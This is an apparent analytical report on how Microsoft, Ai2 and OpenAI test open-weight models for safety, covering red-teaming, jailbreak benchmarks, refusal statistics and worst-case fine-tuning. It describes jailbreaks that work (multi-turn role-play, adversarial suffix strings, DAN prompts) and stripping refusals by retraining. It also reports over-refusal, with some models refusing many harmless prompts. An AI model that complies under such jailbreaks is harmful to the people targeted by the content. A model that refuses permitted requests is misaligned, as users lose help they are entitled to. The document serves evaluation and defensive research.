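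A fifth scenario measured whether answers stuck to the information in the prompt. Microsoft concludes that Phi-3 was better than or comparable to the other developers' models in all five. This is fair for protected content, where the Phi-3 models have clearly lower rates. The jailbreak rates are close, and Llama has the lowest rate for summarising harmful text. Microsoft doesn't report how many conversations the rates are based on, so readers can't tell whether a gap of one or two points is meaningful.

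Surprisingly, a model's score in the jailbreak column also doesn't predict its score on the separate refusal test below. Mistral 7B refused only 4% of unsafe prompts on that test and Phi-3-mini refused 75%, yet their jailbreak defect rates differ by just 3.3 points. One possible reason is that the jailbreak benchmark grades the harm in an answer, not whether the model refused, so a weak model may do well by agreeing to help and then writing something useless. Another is that models that would refuse a single request may comply after several turns of pressure.

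Microsoft used the same benchmarks to compare release candidates and to report the final results, which makes the chosen candidate look slightly better than it is. If five candidates would each refuse 75% of unsafe prompts in the long run, the top score on a test of 200 prompts would average about 78.5% through luck alone, assuming independent errors. A developer can avoid this by choosing a candidate on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

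### The 75% fall in harmful answers

Microsoft gave the Phi-3 models a set of the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of testing and retraining, and the amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) also shows a large fall for Phi-3-mini in the red team's hostile conversations.

Training on the red team's findings clearly changed how the models respond to prompts of that kind, but the size of the fall doesn't show how much they improved against other attacks. Microsoft made training examples in response to the red team's reports, then measured progress on the red team's prompts. It doesn't say that it kept the test prompts, or close variants of them, out of the training data. If some got in, part of the fall may come from the models learning those particular prompts.

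The 75% is also a relative reduction. A fall from 40 harmful answers per 100 to 10 and a fall from 4 to 1 are both 75%, but the first model still has a serious problem. Microsoft cautions that the underlying percentages are inflated because the red team designed its prompts to cause failures. The percentages don't show how often an ordinary user would see a harmful answer.

A developer can easily get a cleaner measurement if the red team withholds some of its prompts from the trainers before the first round. The red team should withhold whole methods of attack as well as individual prompts, because two prompts that use the same trick are nearly the same test. After the last round, the developer reports how much harmful responses fell on each group of prompts. If they fell by 75% on the attacks used in training and 30% on the others, the 30% is the better guide to how the model will handle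 new attacks.

### XSTest: how many prompts each model refused

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures both refusal and over-refusal. The researchers wrote 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, 25 for each of ten types. One asks where to buy a can of coke, and others ask about violence in video games or historical events. They then made 200 unsafe prompts by changing a few words in the safe ones. For example, they changed killing a Python process to killing a person. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse many prompts in both groups.

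Microsoft reports rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 (75.0%) | 58 (23.2%) |
| Phi-3-small | 193 (96.5%) | 66 (26.4%) |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 (79.0%) | 31 (12.4%) |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 163 (81.5%) | 6 (2.4%) |
| Gemma 7B | 191 (95.5%) | 54 (21.6%) |
| Mistral 7B | 8 (4.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

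The prompts are a small sample of everything a user could ask, and a different set would have given slightly different rates. The usual estimate of this sampling error, for a refusal rate p on n prompts, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Phi-3-mini on the unsafe prompts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points, so the rate could plausibly lie between 69% and 81%. The margin for the difference between two models is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference larger than this margin is unlikely to be due to chance.

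| Comparison | Difference on unsafe prompts (points) | Difference on safe prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium | 4.0 ± 8.2 | 10.8 ± 6.6 |
| Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 ± 7.8 | 10.0 ± 4.5 |
| Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-Instruct | 6.5 ± 8.1 | 20.8 ± 5.6 |

None of the differences on the unsafe prompts holds up, but all three on the safe prompts do. So there is no good evidence that Llama refuses harmful requests more reliably than the two Phi-3 models, but there is strong evidence that it refuses far fewer harmless ones. Microsoft's statement that Llama "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused 31 safe prompts and Llama refused 6.

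The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A test that compares them prompt by prompt would usually be more sensitive. Llama refused 13 more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini, and this gap would be statistically significant if the two models disagreed on no more than 43 of the 200. The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the totals, but the weights and prompts are public, so an outsider can run both models and count them.

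Phi-3-small refused 43 more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini, a difference of 21.5 percentage points, which is far more than chance would explain. Yet the *Phi-3 Technical Report* states that Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium went through the same red-teaming process as Phi-3-mini, with identical datasets and slightly more samples. The same process can evidently produce quite different behaviour in models of different sizes, so a developer has to test each size separately.

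Every XSTest prompt is a single English sentence, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the unsafe prompts aren't a comprehensive safety evaluation. Refusal rates also depend on how partial refusals are counted, where a model declines but then answers anyway. Röttger and colleagues read the answers by hand and counted partial refusals separately. An early version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Microsoft reports a single refusal rate for each group of prompts and doesn't explain how it counted partial refusals, so its rates may not be comparable with those in other papers.

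### Phi-3.5 in four languages

The original Phi-3 models had no curated training data in languages other than English, and the red team tested them only in English. In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger mixture-of-experts model, both of which supported more languages. The red team had fluent speakers test Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They used translations of the same prompts in each language, added known jailbreaks, and tried longer conversations, some built around a particular culture.

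The model usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused English requests slightly more often, but the testers found no significant difference between languages in the harmful content it produced. It often refused requests in other languages by replying in English, which is safe but of little help to someone who doesn't read English.

Results were less even in an automated test, in which Microsoft ran about 2,800 malicious prompts per language and GPT-4 judged which answers were refusals. Phi-3.5-MoE refused 87.8% in Spanish and 65.9% in Chinese, a gap far too large to be sampling error. The comparison model, Mistral-Nemo, had a similar gap, so the difference may partly come from the translated prompts or GPT-4's grading. On Microsoft's test of whether a model continues harmful text, Phi-3.5-MoE's defect rates in the two languages were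 almost the same, at 0.8% and 0.7%. The model may be avoiding harm in Chinese without openly refusing, but a native speaker would have to read the answers to confirm this.

Using role-play over several turns, testers got Phi-3.5-MoE to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. Microsoft published this finding but mentions no later round that fixed the problem. Publishing the finding was still useful, because a company that builds a chatbot on the model can limit the length of conversations or add a filter.

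### Harms outside the tests

For Phi-3, Microsoft mainly tested whether a model would produce offensive or abusive text, protected material or illegal advice. The paper doesn't mention any test of whether the models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It treats phishing and cybersecurity as kinds of harmful content, and doesn't measure whether a phishing email deceives anyone or whether malicious code runs. Microsoft also didn't report retraining the models to see how easily their refusals could be removed. For serious misuse, Microsoft relies on its claim that Phi-3 adds no meaningful marginal risk.

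The red team did little testing in languages with less training data, and Microsoft warns that safety training in English may not carry over to those languages. The company also says it has not evaluated the models for every possible use, and it leaves further tests and filters to developers who build on the models.

### How Microsoft tested the later releases

Microsoft kept parts of the Phi-3 method for its next models, but its published accounts differ a lot from one release to the next.

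| Release | Microsoft's red team | Retraining after its findings | Safety figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Two weeks | Yes | Five in-house benchmark scores |
| Phi-4-mini | Repeated testing | Yes | Harmful content, known jailbreaks, XSTest, eight languages |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Extensive testing | Not reported | The same tests, plus speech and images |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Hate-speech recognition only |
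| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two defect rates |

Microsoft repeated the cycle of testing and retraining with Phi-4. The red team spent two weeks imitating both ordinary and hostile users. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) states that the model behaved much like Phi-3 and that Microsoft trained away several risky behaviours the testers found. The report doesn't identify those behaviours, give figures for how often they occurred or state whether the testers checked the retrained model.

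The red team also used a program to generate strings of characters that get Phi-3-medium to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. These strings didn't work on Phi-4, which is mildly reassuring about old attacks. But an attacker can use the same kind of program to find new strings for any model whose weights they have, and Phi-4's weights are public. Abdin and colleagues don't report running the program on Phi-4 directly, which would have been a more relevant test.

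On the in-house benchmark, most of Phi-4's defect rates were lower than those of Phi-3-medium. Its jailbreak rate was 7.3%, compared with 11.1%, and its rate for protected content was 12.1%, compared with 25.1%. But its rate for continuing harmful text was 3.6%, up from 1.0% and higher than that of any other developer's model in the comparison. The discussion of the results doesn't mention this increase. Another round of testing and retraining should address it, or at least identify its cause.

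Microsoft also changed the model that played the user and graded the answers, from GPT-4 for Phi-3 to GPT-4o for Phi-4, according to Abdin and colleagues. Yet the defect rates they list for Gemma, Llama 3 and the older Mistral model match those in the Phi-3 paper to the third decimal place. Microsoft probably copied the old scores instead of running those models again. If so, some of the apparent change between Phi-3 and Phi-4 could come from the new grader.

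Safety examples made up a small share of Phi-4's preference training. In the first of two DPO stages, 3,000 of about 250,000 examples (1%) belonged to a group covering safety and questions the model couldn't answer. In the second stage, about 44,000 of 842,000 (5%) did. These shares may be enough, because a modest number of well-chosen examples can change how a model refuses. But the published totals don't separate the safety examples from those meant to stop the model inventing facts.

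*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside review, gave Microsoft credit for reporting Phi-4's red teaming. It gave no credit for reporting safety evaluations, because the published results didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The credit for red teaming was generous, because the description of that work contains no failure rate.

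Microsoft announced Phi-4 in December 2024 and said it would release the weights within a week. It released them the following month, according to Tweakers' *Microsoft maakt zijn kleine taalmodel Phi-4 opensource*. The delay alone isn't evidence that a safety result held up the release.

The 2025 models Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal have the most detailed results after Phi-3. In the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft calls its approach to text safety "almost identical" to the earlier one. The red team examined Phi-4-mini repeatedly, and the developers made new training data from the team's findings. The developers also used GPT-4o-mini to translate the safety data into the main supported languages.

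XSTest results can be roughly compared across generations, provided Microsoft scored them the same way each time. Phi-3-mini refused 150 of the 200 unsafe prompts, Phi-3.5-mini 174 and Phi-4-mini 187. The rise from 150 to 187 is well outside the margin of error. Refusals of the 250 safe prompts barely changed, going from 58 to 53 to 52. The later models therefore became better at refusing harmful requests without becoming more cautious about harmless ones, though Phi-4-mini still refused about one in five safe prompts. These results are better evidence of progress than the 75% fall, because people outside Microsoft wrote the prompts.

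Another test used simulated hostile conversations, first without jailbreaks and then with known jailbreaks added to the prompts. The table shows the average share of answers with harmful content.

| Model | Without jailbreaks | With known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 4% | 2.25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.25% | 14% |

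Oddly, adding a jailbreak made both Phi-4 models safer. Microsoft suggests that the models detect the jailbreak and respond more cautiously. This is plausible, but it would mean the result depends on the jailbreak being familiar. A new jailbreak would probably produce results closer to those in the first column, or worse. Testers should include jailbreaks that appeared after the model's training data was complete.

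The red team found this kind of gap in Phi-4-multimodal, which also accepts speech and images. The model was more likely to give undesirable answers when testers manipulated the context or used persuasion, and persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian. The report doesn't give a rate or describe a fix. Automated results alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model's average defect rate was lower in Italian than in Chinese.

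Microsoft tested whether the model would guess personal details, such as a speaker's religion or medical conditions, from their voice, a risk that only speech creates. It played hundreds of recordings and asked for such guesses. Phi-4-multimodal complied with 27% of the prompts, and Qwen2-Audio with 49%. Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, lowered Phi-4-multimodal's rate to 0.4%. But whoever runs the downloaded model writes the system prompt, so 27% is the relevant figure for the weights. Microsoft also acknowledges that its audio training contained only voices and no jailbreaks designed for sound.

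Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a version of Phi-4, to work through problems in long written steps. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes automated conversations that tested for jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of protected material. The model showed a "minor regression" from Phi-4, but Microsoft gives no figures with the phrase, so readers can't check that it was minor. The safety section doesn't mention the AI Red Team.

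The report does give figures for ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and neutral statements about 13 groups of people. Phi-4-reasoning correctly identified 86.7% of the toxic statements, up from 72.6% for Phi-4. But it wrongly labelled more of the neutral ones as toxic, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 84.7%. These results are relevant to someone who wants to use the model as a content filter, but they are weak evidence about what it will write, because a model can recognise an insult and still produce one on request.

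Reasoning models are also harder to grade. Their reasoning may repeat a harmful request or imagine a bad example before reaching a refusal. Microsoft notes that the judging models can wrongly flag this, or miss a real problem in a long text. Testers should grade the reasoning and the final answer separately and have a person read a sample of both. Users of an open-weight model can read the reasoning too, so dangerous instructions there are a failure even if the final answer is a refusal.

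Microsoft used public safety datasets, including hateful images and harmful requests, to train Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a March 2026 model. It also ran automated red teaming on its cloud platform. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) gives a defect rate of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. It doesn't give the number of prompts, break the rates down by type of harm or compare them with another model's. Microsoft tested for jailbreaks but published no separate rate for them. The report mentions no human testers from the AI Red Team.

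The two figures show that the model is weaker on images, where the defect rate is about three times as high. Repeating the Phi-3 process would have meant using this result to choose the next round's training data. Microsoft may have done this, but the report describes only one set of results. The report also says that logs of the model's benchmark runs will be made public. Similar logs for the safety tests would let outsiders check what the 1.4% and 4.5% measure.

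Faisal reports that Microsoft presented Aion Instruct, the successor to Phi-4-mini in Edge, as smaller and faster, with comparable quality on everyday web tasks. Evaluators should ask for the same comparison on safety. The Phi-4-mini results are a starting point, and because both models' weights are public, anyone can run XSTest on them and compare the answers prompt by prompt.

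## Scoring safety on public benchmarks: the Allen Institute's Olmo

Ai2 scores its models on public benchmarks and publishes the code that runs them, whereas outsiders can't run the internal benchmark that Microsoft relied on most for Phi-3. Ai2's suite goes back to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes its post-training recipe for Meta's Llama models. Ai2 used the same suite for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, so readers can compare the two generations.

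### The six benchmarks and their grader

| Benchmark | Prompts | What they ask | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | Help with cybercrime, drugs, harassment, copyright infringement and other harms | A safe answer |
| Do Anything Now (DAN) | 300 | Harmful requests adapted from HarmBench, wrapped in a well-known family of jailbreaks | A refusal |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Questions about bad behaviour and orders to write toxic text, using 13 jailbreak methods | A refusal |
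| WildJailbreak-Test | 2,000 harmful, 250 harmless | Elaborate jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble them | Refusing the harmful prompts, answering the harmless ones |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 | Adversarial prompts, some synthetic and some from real users | A safe answer |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe, 250 safe | Pairs of similar-looking safe and unsafe requests | Refusing the unsafe prompts, answering the safe ones |

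Ai2 grades all six benchmarks with WildGuard, a classifier it built that labels each answer as harmful or not and, separately, as a refusal or not. It uses the harm label for HarmBench and WildGuard-Test and the refusal label for the other four. A vague answer that helps nobody passes under the harm label but fails under the refusal label. A DAN score of 75 therefore means that the model refused three quarters of the prompts, and its answers to the rest were not necessarily harmful.

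A mistake that WildGuard makes regularly will affect all six scores. With a single classifier, even a small error rate matters. If a model complies with 10% of harmful prompts, and the classifier mislabels 5% of compliant answers and 5% of refusals, the measured rate will be 14%, because the classifier counts some of the many refusals as compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses an ensemble of evaluator models instead.

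The suite's overall score is a plain average of the six benchmarks. WildJailbreak counts as one benchmark, so its two halves are averaged first:

safety score = (HarmBench + DAN + TrustLLM + WildGuard-Test + XSTest + (WildJailbreak harmful + WildJailbreak harmless) / 2) / 6

All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A benchmark's weight doesn't depend on how many prompts it has, so one DAN prompt counts about 13 times as much as one harmful WildJailbreak prompt.

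The formula also rewards caution heavily. A model that refused every prompt would get 100 on four benchmarks, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44.4 on XSTest, assuming WildGuard labelled each refusal correctly. Its average would be 82.4, higher than those of several useful models.

Ai2 left four more benchmarks out of the average and did not use them during development, so they serve as a check on the rest. StrongReject applies 37 jailbreak techniques to forbidden requests and grades the answers with its own classifier. ToxiGen prompts models to write insulting sentences about groups of people. Nearly every model in the comparison scores close to 100 on it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. BBQ tests for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions.

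The fourth, WMDP, consists of factual questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Ai2 reports the error rate as the safety score, so less knowledge of these subjects gives a model a higher score. An answer in the wrong format also counts as an error, so bad formatting can raise the score.

### The Olmo 3 scores

Ai2 itself ran all the models below and averaged three runs for each safety benchmark. Averaging the component scores gives the published averages to within a tenth of a point.

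| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | | | 91.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | | | 78.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning on | | | 68.3 |
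| IBM Granite 3.3 8B | | | 74.3 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | | | 72.1 |
| NVIDIA OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | | | 30.3 |

The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The Instruct models score well against others of their size, although the 7-billion-parameter version scores 3.5 points below its Olmo 2 predecessor. The original Think models did much worse. Reasoning itself may partly explain this, since Qwen 3 8B also loses about ten points when it reasons before answering.

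Ai2 strips out the written reasoning before grading, so the Think scores don't count dangerous instructions that appear only there.

OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B refused 2.3% of the DAN prompts and 0.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. It is a specialised reasoning model, not one of the main Nemotron releases, but anyone can download it. It beats the 7-billion-parameter Olmo on both sets of competition mathematics problems, but those results don't show how rarely it refuses jailbreak prompts.

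### Losses and gains that cancel out

The final training stage lowered the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's average by 2.3 points, but the component scores show a larger problem with jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | 7B Instruct: fine-tuned | 7B: preference-optimised | 7B: final | 32B Instruct: fine-tuned | 32B: preference-optimised | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
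| DAN | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| TrustLLM | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| WildGuard-Test | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |

DAN and TrustLLM account for almost all of the 2.3 points. Both falls are slightly larger than the 95% margins for prompt sampling, which are about 6.5 points for DAN and 5.3 for TrustLLM. Over all of post-training, the number of DAN prompts the model failed to refuse rose from about 30 to about 74 out of 300. HarmBench improved over the same period, so the model refused more plain requests but fewer disguised ones.

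The 32-billion-parameter model changed most during preference optimisation. It refused about 640 fewer of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered about 32 more of the 250 harmless ones. Because the harmful and harmless sets have equal weight, the overall average fell by only 1.6 points.

StrongReject scores support the view that the models became easier to jailbreak. The smaller model's score fell from 93.5 after fine-tuning to 88.1 in the final version, and the larger model's fell from 95.5 to 91.7. Ai2 hadn't used StrongReject during development, and a different classifier grades it, so the fall is hard to explain by tuning to the six benchmarks or by a quirk of WildGuard.

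A single average also mixes a model's baseline safety with its resistance to attack, which a tester should keep separate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sets a baseline with unmodified prompts, then tests how far the system's behaviour holds up under attack. The Olmo suite allows a rough version of that comparison because its DAN prompts adapt requests from HarmBench.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 32B Think | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | K2-V2 70B | Granite 3.3 8B |
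|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 75.4 | 73.5 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 86.3 |
| DAN | 23.4 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 100.0 | 36.8 |
| TrustLLM | 72.0 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 63.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 39.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 | 99.6 | 66.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 98.8 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 5.7 | 84.7 |
| WildGuard-Test | 93.8 | 89.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 93.8 |
| XSTest | 90.9 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Average | 70.7 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 88.5 | 74.3 |

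Granite drops from 86.3 on HarmBench to 36.8 on DAN, the lowest DAN score among the small non-reasoning models Ai2 compared. Yet it refuses harmful WildJailbreak prompts about as often as Olmo 3 7B Instruct. A company choosing Granite would need to know that one old family of jailbreaks works unusually well on it, and the overall score of 74.3 doesn't show this. The gap between the first two rows is only approximate, because the benchmarks use different labels.

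K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, has the highest average in the table. But it also refuses 94% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so it seems to reject nearly anything that looks like a jailbreak. If the two halves of WildJailbreak counted as separate benchmarks in the average, K2-V2 and Olmo 3.1 32B Think would tie at 83.4. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing separate scores for harmful prompts refused and harmless prompts answered.

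Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Instruct on about 228,000 examples of tool use and on multi-turn conversations, but none of the suite's ten benchmarks tests for harmful actions with tools or harmful requests that build up over a conversation. *Tulu 3* had already left multi-turn use, tools and languages other than English for later work.

### The safety training data

Ai2 took its safety examples from three public datasets. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) describes WildJailbreak as a set of 262,000 training examples, built with a program that finds and reproduces attacks people have devised. WildGuardMix contains 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. CoCoNot covers requests a model shouldn't comply with, whatever the reason, including questions it can't answer.

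| Training stage | Safety examples | All examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Think, preference optimisation | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference optimisation | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | |
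| Instruct, reinforcement learning | No safety category | 171,950 | |

The shares don't explain the scores. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Think model refused 17.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts and its Instruct counterpart refused 83.5%, although both had trained on prompts from the same three datasets. Ai2 had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write the answers to those prompts for Think, but for Instruct it replaced answers from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1. If R1 complied with many of the harmful prompts, the Think model would have learned to comply as well.

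The answers used in preference optimisation may also explain part of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's drop in safety score at that stage. For many pairs, Ai2 took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model, on the principle that a model learns more when the gap in quality is large. Ai2 used Qwen 3 32B with reasoning off, and in that mode it refuses only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Some of the preferred answers may therefore be well-written responses that comply with a jailbreak. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Instruct model's score fell far less at the same stage.

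The effect of reinforcement learning on safety is harder to interpret. The training prompts cover mathematics, code, exact instructions and general chat, but not safety. That absence may not explain the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's drop in safety, because the Think model trained on a similar mix and its safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when Ai2 extended the run from 750 steps to 2,300. Its refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts nearly tripled, though it also answered fewer harmless ones. Ai2's discussion of the longer run describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged and doesn't mention the rise in safety. The rise seems to have been unplanned, and another long run could just as easily lower the score.

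Adding safety examples appears to do little harm to a model's other skills. In an experiment in *Tulu 3*, removing them from supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on five other skills from 64.1 to 63.7. In a small trial for Olmo 3 Instruct, however, the average fell from 29.0 to 27.0 when Ai2 added safety data, mostly because of one coding test.

WildGuard-Test and WildJailbreak-Test are also not independent of the training data. They come from the same projects, as does the classifier that grades the answers. Ai2 removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test prompt's eight-token sequences. This filter catches copies of test prompts but keeps other prompts in the same style. The final 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 99.6 on WildGuard-Test, which probably predicts how it handles familiar types of attack better than how it handles new ones.

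### Filtering before training

Ai2 also removed material before pre-training. For web pages, it blocked known spam and adult sites and dropped pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or not in English, which reduced the set from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. It then removed duplicates and sorted the rest by topic and quality.

Ai2's main concern with academic PDFs was private information. It used one model to check the first page for items such as government ID numbers, or medical and employment details linked to a named person. A second model classified the type of document, because a researcher's name and employer are normal in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. Ai2 kept document types meant for the public and removed 4.9% of the PDFs at this step.

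These filters reduce pornography, spam and leaked records. The main account of them describes no filter for dangerous technical knowledge, and Ai2 increased the share of science and software text because doing so improved the models. Olmo 3.1 32B Think answers about 67% of the WMDP weapons questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the knowledge behind those answers is ordinary science, but the score means that refusals are the main barrier between a user and whatever the model knows.

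### What a checker can do with a fully open model

Someone testing a Phi or Granite model can measure how often it refuses, but has to guess why. With Olmo, they can follow the refusals back through training. Take the suspicion that Qwen's answers taught Olmo to comply with jailbreaks:

1. Download the fine-tuned, preference-optimised and final versions of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, and run the published WildJailbreak test on all three to confirm the scores.
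2. List the harmful prompts that the first version refused and the second answered.
3. Open the preference dataset, pick out the pairs with harmful prompts, and count how many of the preferred answers comply.
4. Remove or replace those pairs, repeat the preference stage with Ai2's code, and test the result.

The last step is essential, because finding a similar example in the training data doesn't prove that the example caused the behaviour. It is also the most expensive step. Ai2 puts the cost of training the original 32-billion-parameter Think model at about $2.75 million. But an outsider needs to repeat only one stage and could start with the small model, for which Ai2 used 16 processors at the preference stage. A university laboratory could afford that, though it couldn't run the same test on a model whose training data is secret.

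Readers can also check things about Olmo that they have to take on trust from other developers, such as whether test prompts got into the training data. Microsoft's claim of a 75% fall in harmful answers would be much easier to judge if Microsoft gave the same access.

### Versions that never learned to refuse

Besides the base models, Ai2 publishes a series called RL-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. RL-Zero is useful for research because the learning starts from a known point, but its training skips the stages that contained the safety examples. The published safety scores begin with the fine-tuned versions and don't cover the base models or RL-Zero.

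These versions mainly save a malicious user the work of retraining the finished Olmo, which matters most to people who lack the skill to do it. The added risk is probably small at Olmo's level of ability, but it may be larger for a stronger model.

Safety tests of base models such as Olmicro, which Ai2 released in 2026, should measure what the models could help someone do rather than how often they refuse requests.

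### Can openness stand in for testing?

In August 2024, Ai2 described AI safety as "a technical problem" to be solved at every stage from data to evaluation, and said the research has to happen in the open. It argued that outsiders who see only a closed model's answers can't learn what the model knows or which data shaped a response, and that companies then patch reported failures one at a time without documenting the repairs. Ai2 also considers the problem too large for any one institute, so it gives others the data, models and tests they need to work on it.

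Releasing the data and checkpoints lets outsiders test a model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will, and volunteers have no duty to cover the harms that matter most. Outsiders may also find a serious fault only after people have downloaded the model. Whether a model is safe enough to publish isn't only a technical question, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and have the authority to stop the release.

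Ai2 can reply that it tests its models on ten benchmarks and at every stage of post-training, and that its tables show weaknesses that other developers' summaries would have left out. Every criticism of the Olmo averages above relies on figures that Ai2 chose to publish. Openness also helps with later models, because if someone traces a weakness to Olmo's data, Ai2 can fix the cause in the next version and other developers can fix it in models that use the same datasets.

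The reply makes a convincing case for open research but doesn't show whether a particular release was ready. Judging that requires knowing who attacked the model before publication and what result would have stopped the release. The 2024 statement announces a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), intended to bring activities such as red teaming "to light for the larger community". The safety evaluation in the Olmo 3 paper consists of automated benchmarks and mentions no human red team.

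To choose which version of the Instruct model to release, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning from two candidates, ranked the results by average benchmark score, considered the length of the answers, and finished with a "vibe test", an informal set of questions meant to catch bad behaviour that the benchmarks miss. Ai2's description of this process includes no minimum safety score. The final 7-billion-parameter model had a lower safety average than it did at either of its two earlier stages, and the discussion of its main results doesn't mention the drop.

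Ai2 has a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board, which review its research against ethical standards. The 2024 statement doesn't explicitly give either body the power to hold back a model. If Ai2 had set a pass mark for jailbreaks before training and one of these bodies had enforced it, Ai2 would have had to either fix the final 7-billion-parameter version or explain why failing to refuse 74 of 300 DAN prompts was acceptable.

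## Testing for dangerous capabilities and for altered models

Benchmarks such as XSTest and HarmBench record how a model responds to harmful requests. They don't measure how much it could help with those requests if it stopped refusing, and further training can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. A developer needs two other tests to measure this. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model could materially help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A worst-case test runs the same check on a version the developer has altered to be as harmful as possible.

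A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it would do on either test. OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B refuses almost no jailbreak prompts, but it could still be less dangerous than a much more capable model that refuses nearly all of them.

### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It ran both kinds of test beforehand and published the results, so gpt-oss is a useful comparison for the other four developers. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, about as many as Nemotron 3 Super, and runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

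OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the extra work was needed because OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access after the release. OpenAI made altered versions of gpt-oss-120b for biology and cybersecurity, which it kept private, to represent what a skilled attacker with a large budget might achieve. It wanted to see whether either version reached "High", a capability level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

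In biology, OpenAI compared the models with human experts:

| Test | Human baseline | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | All above |
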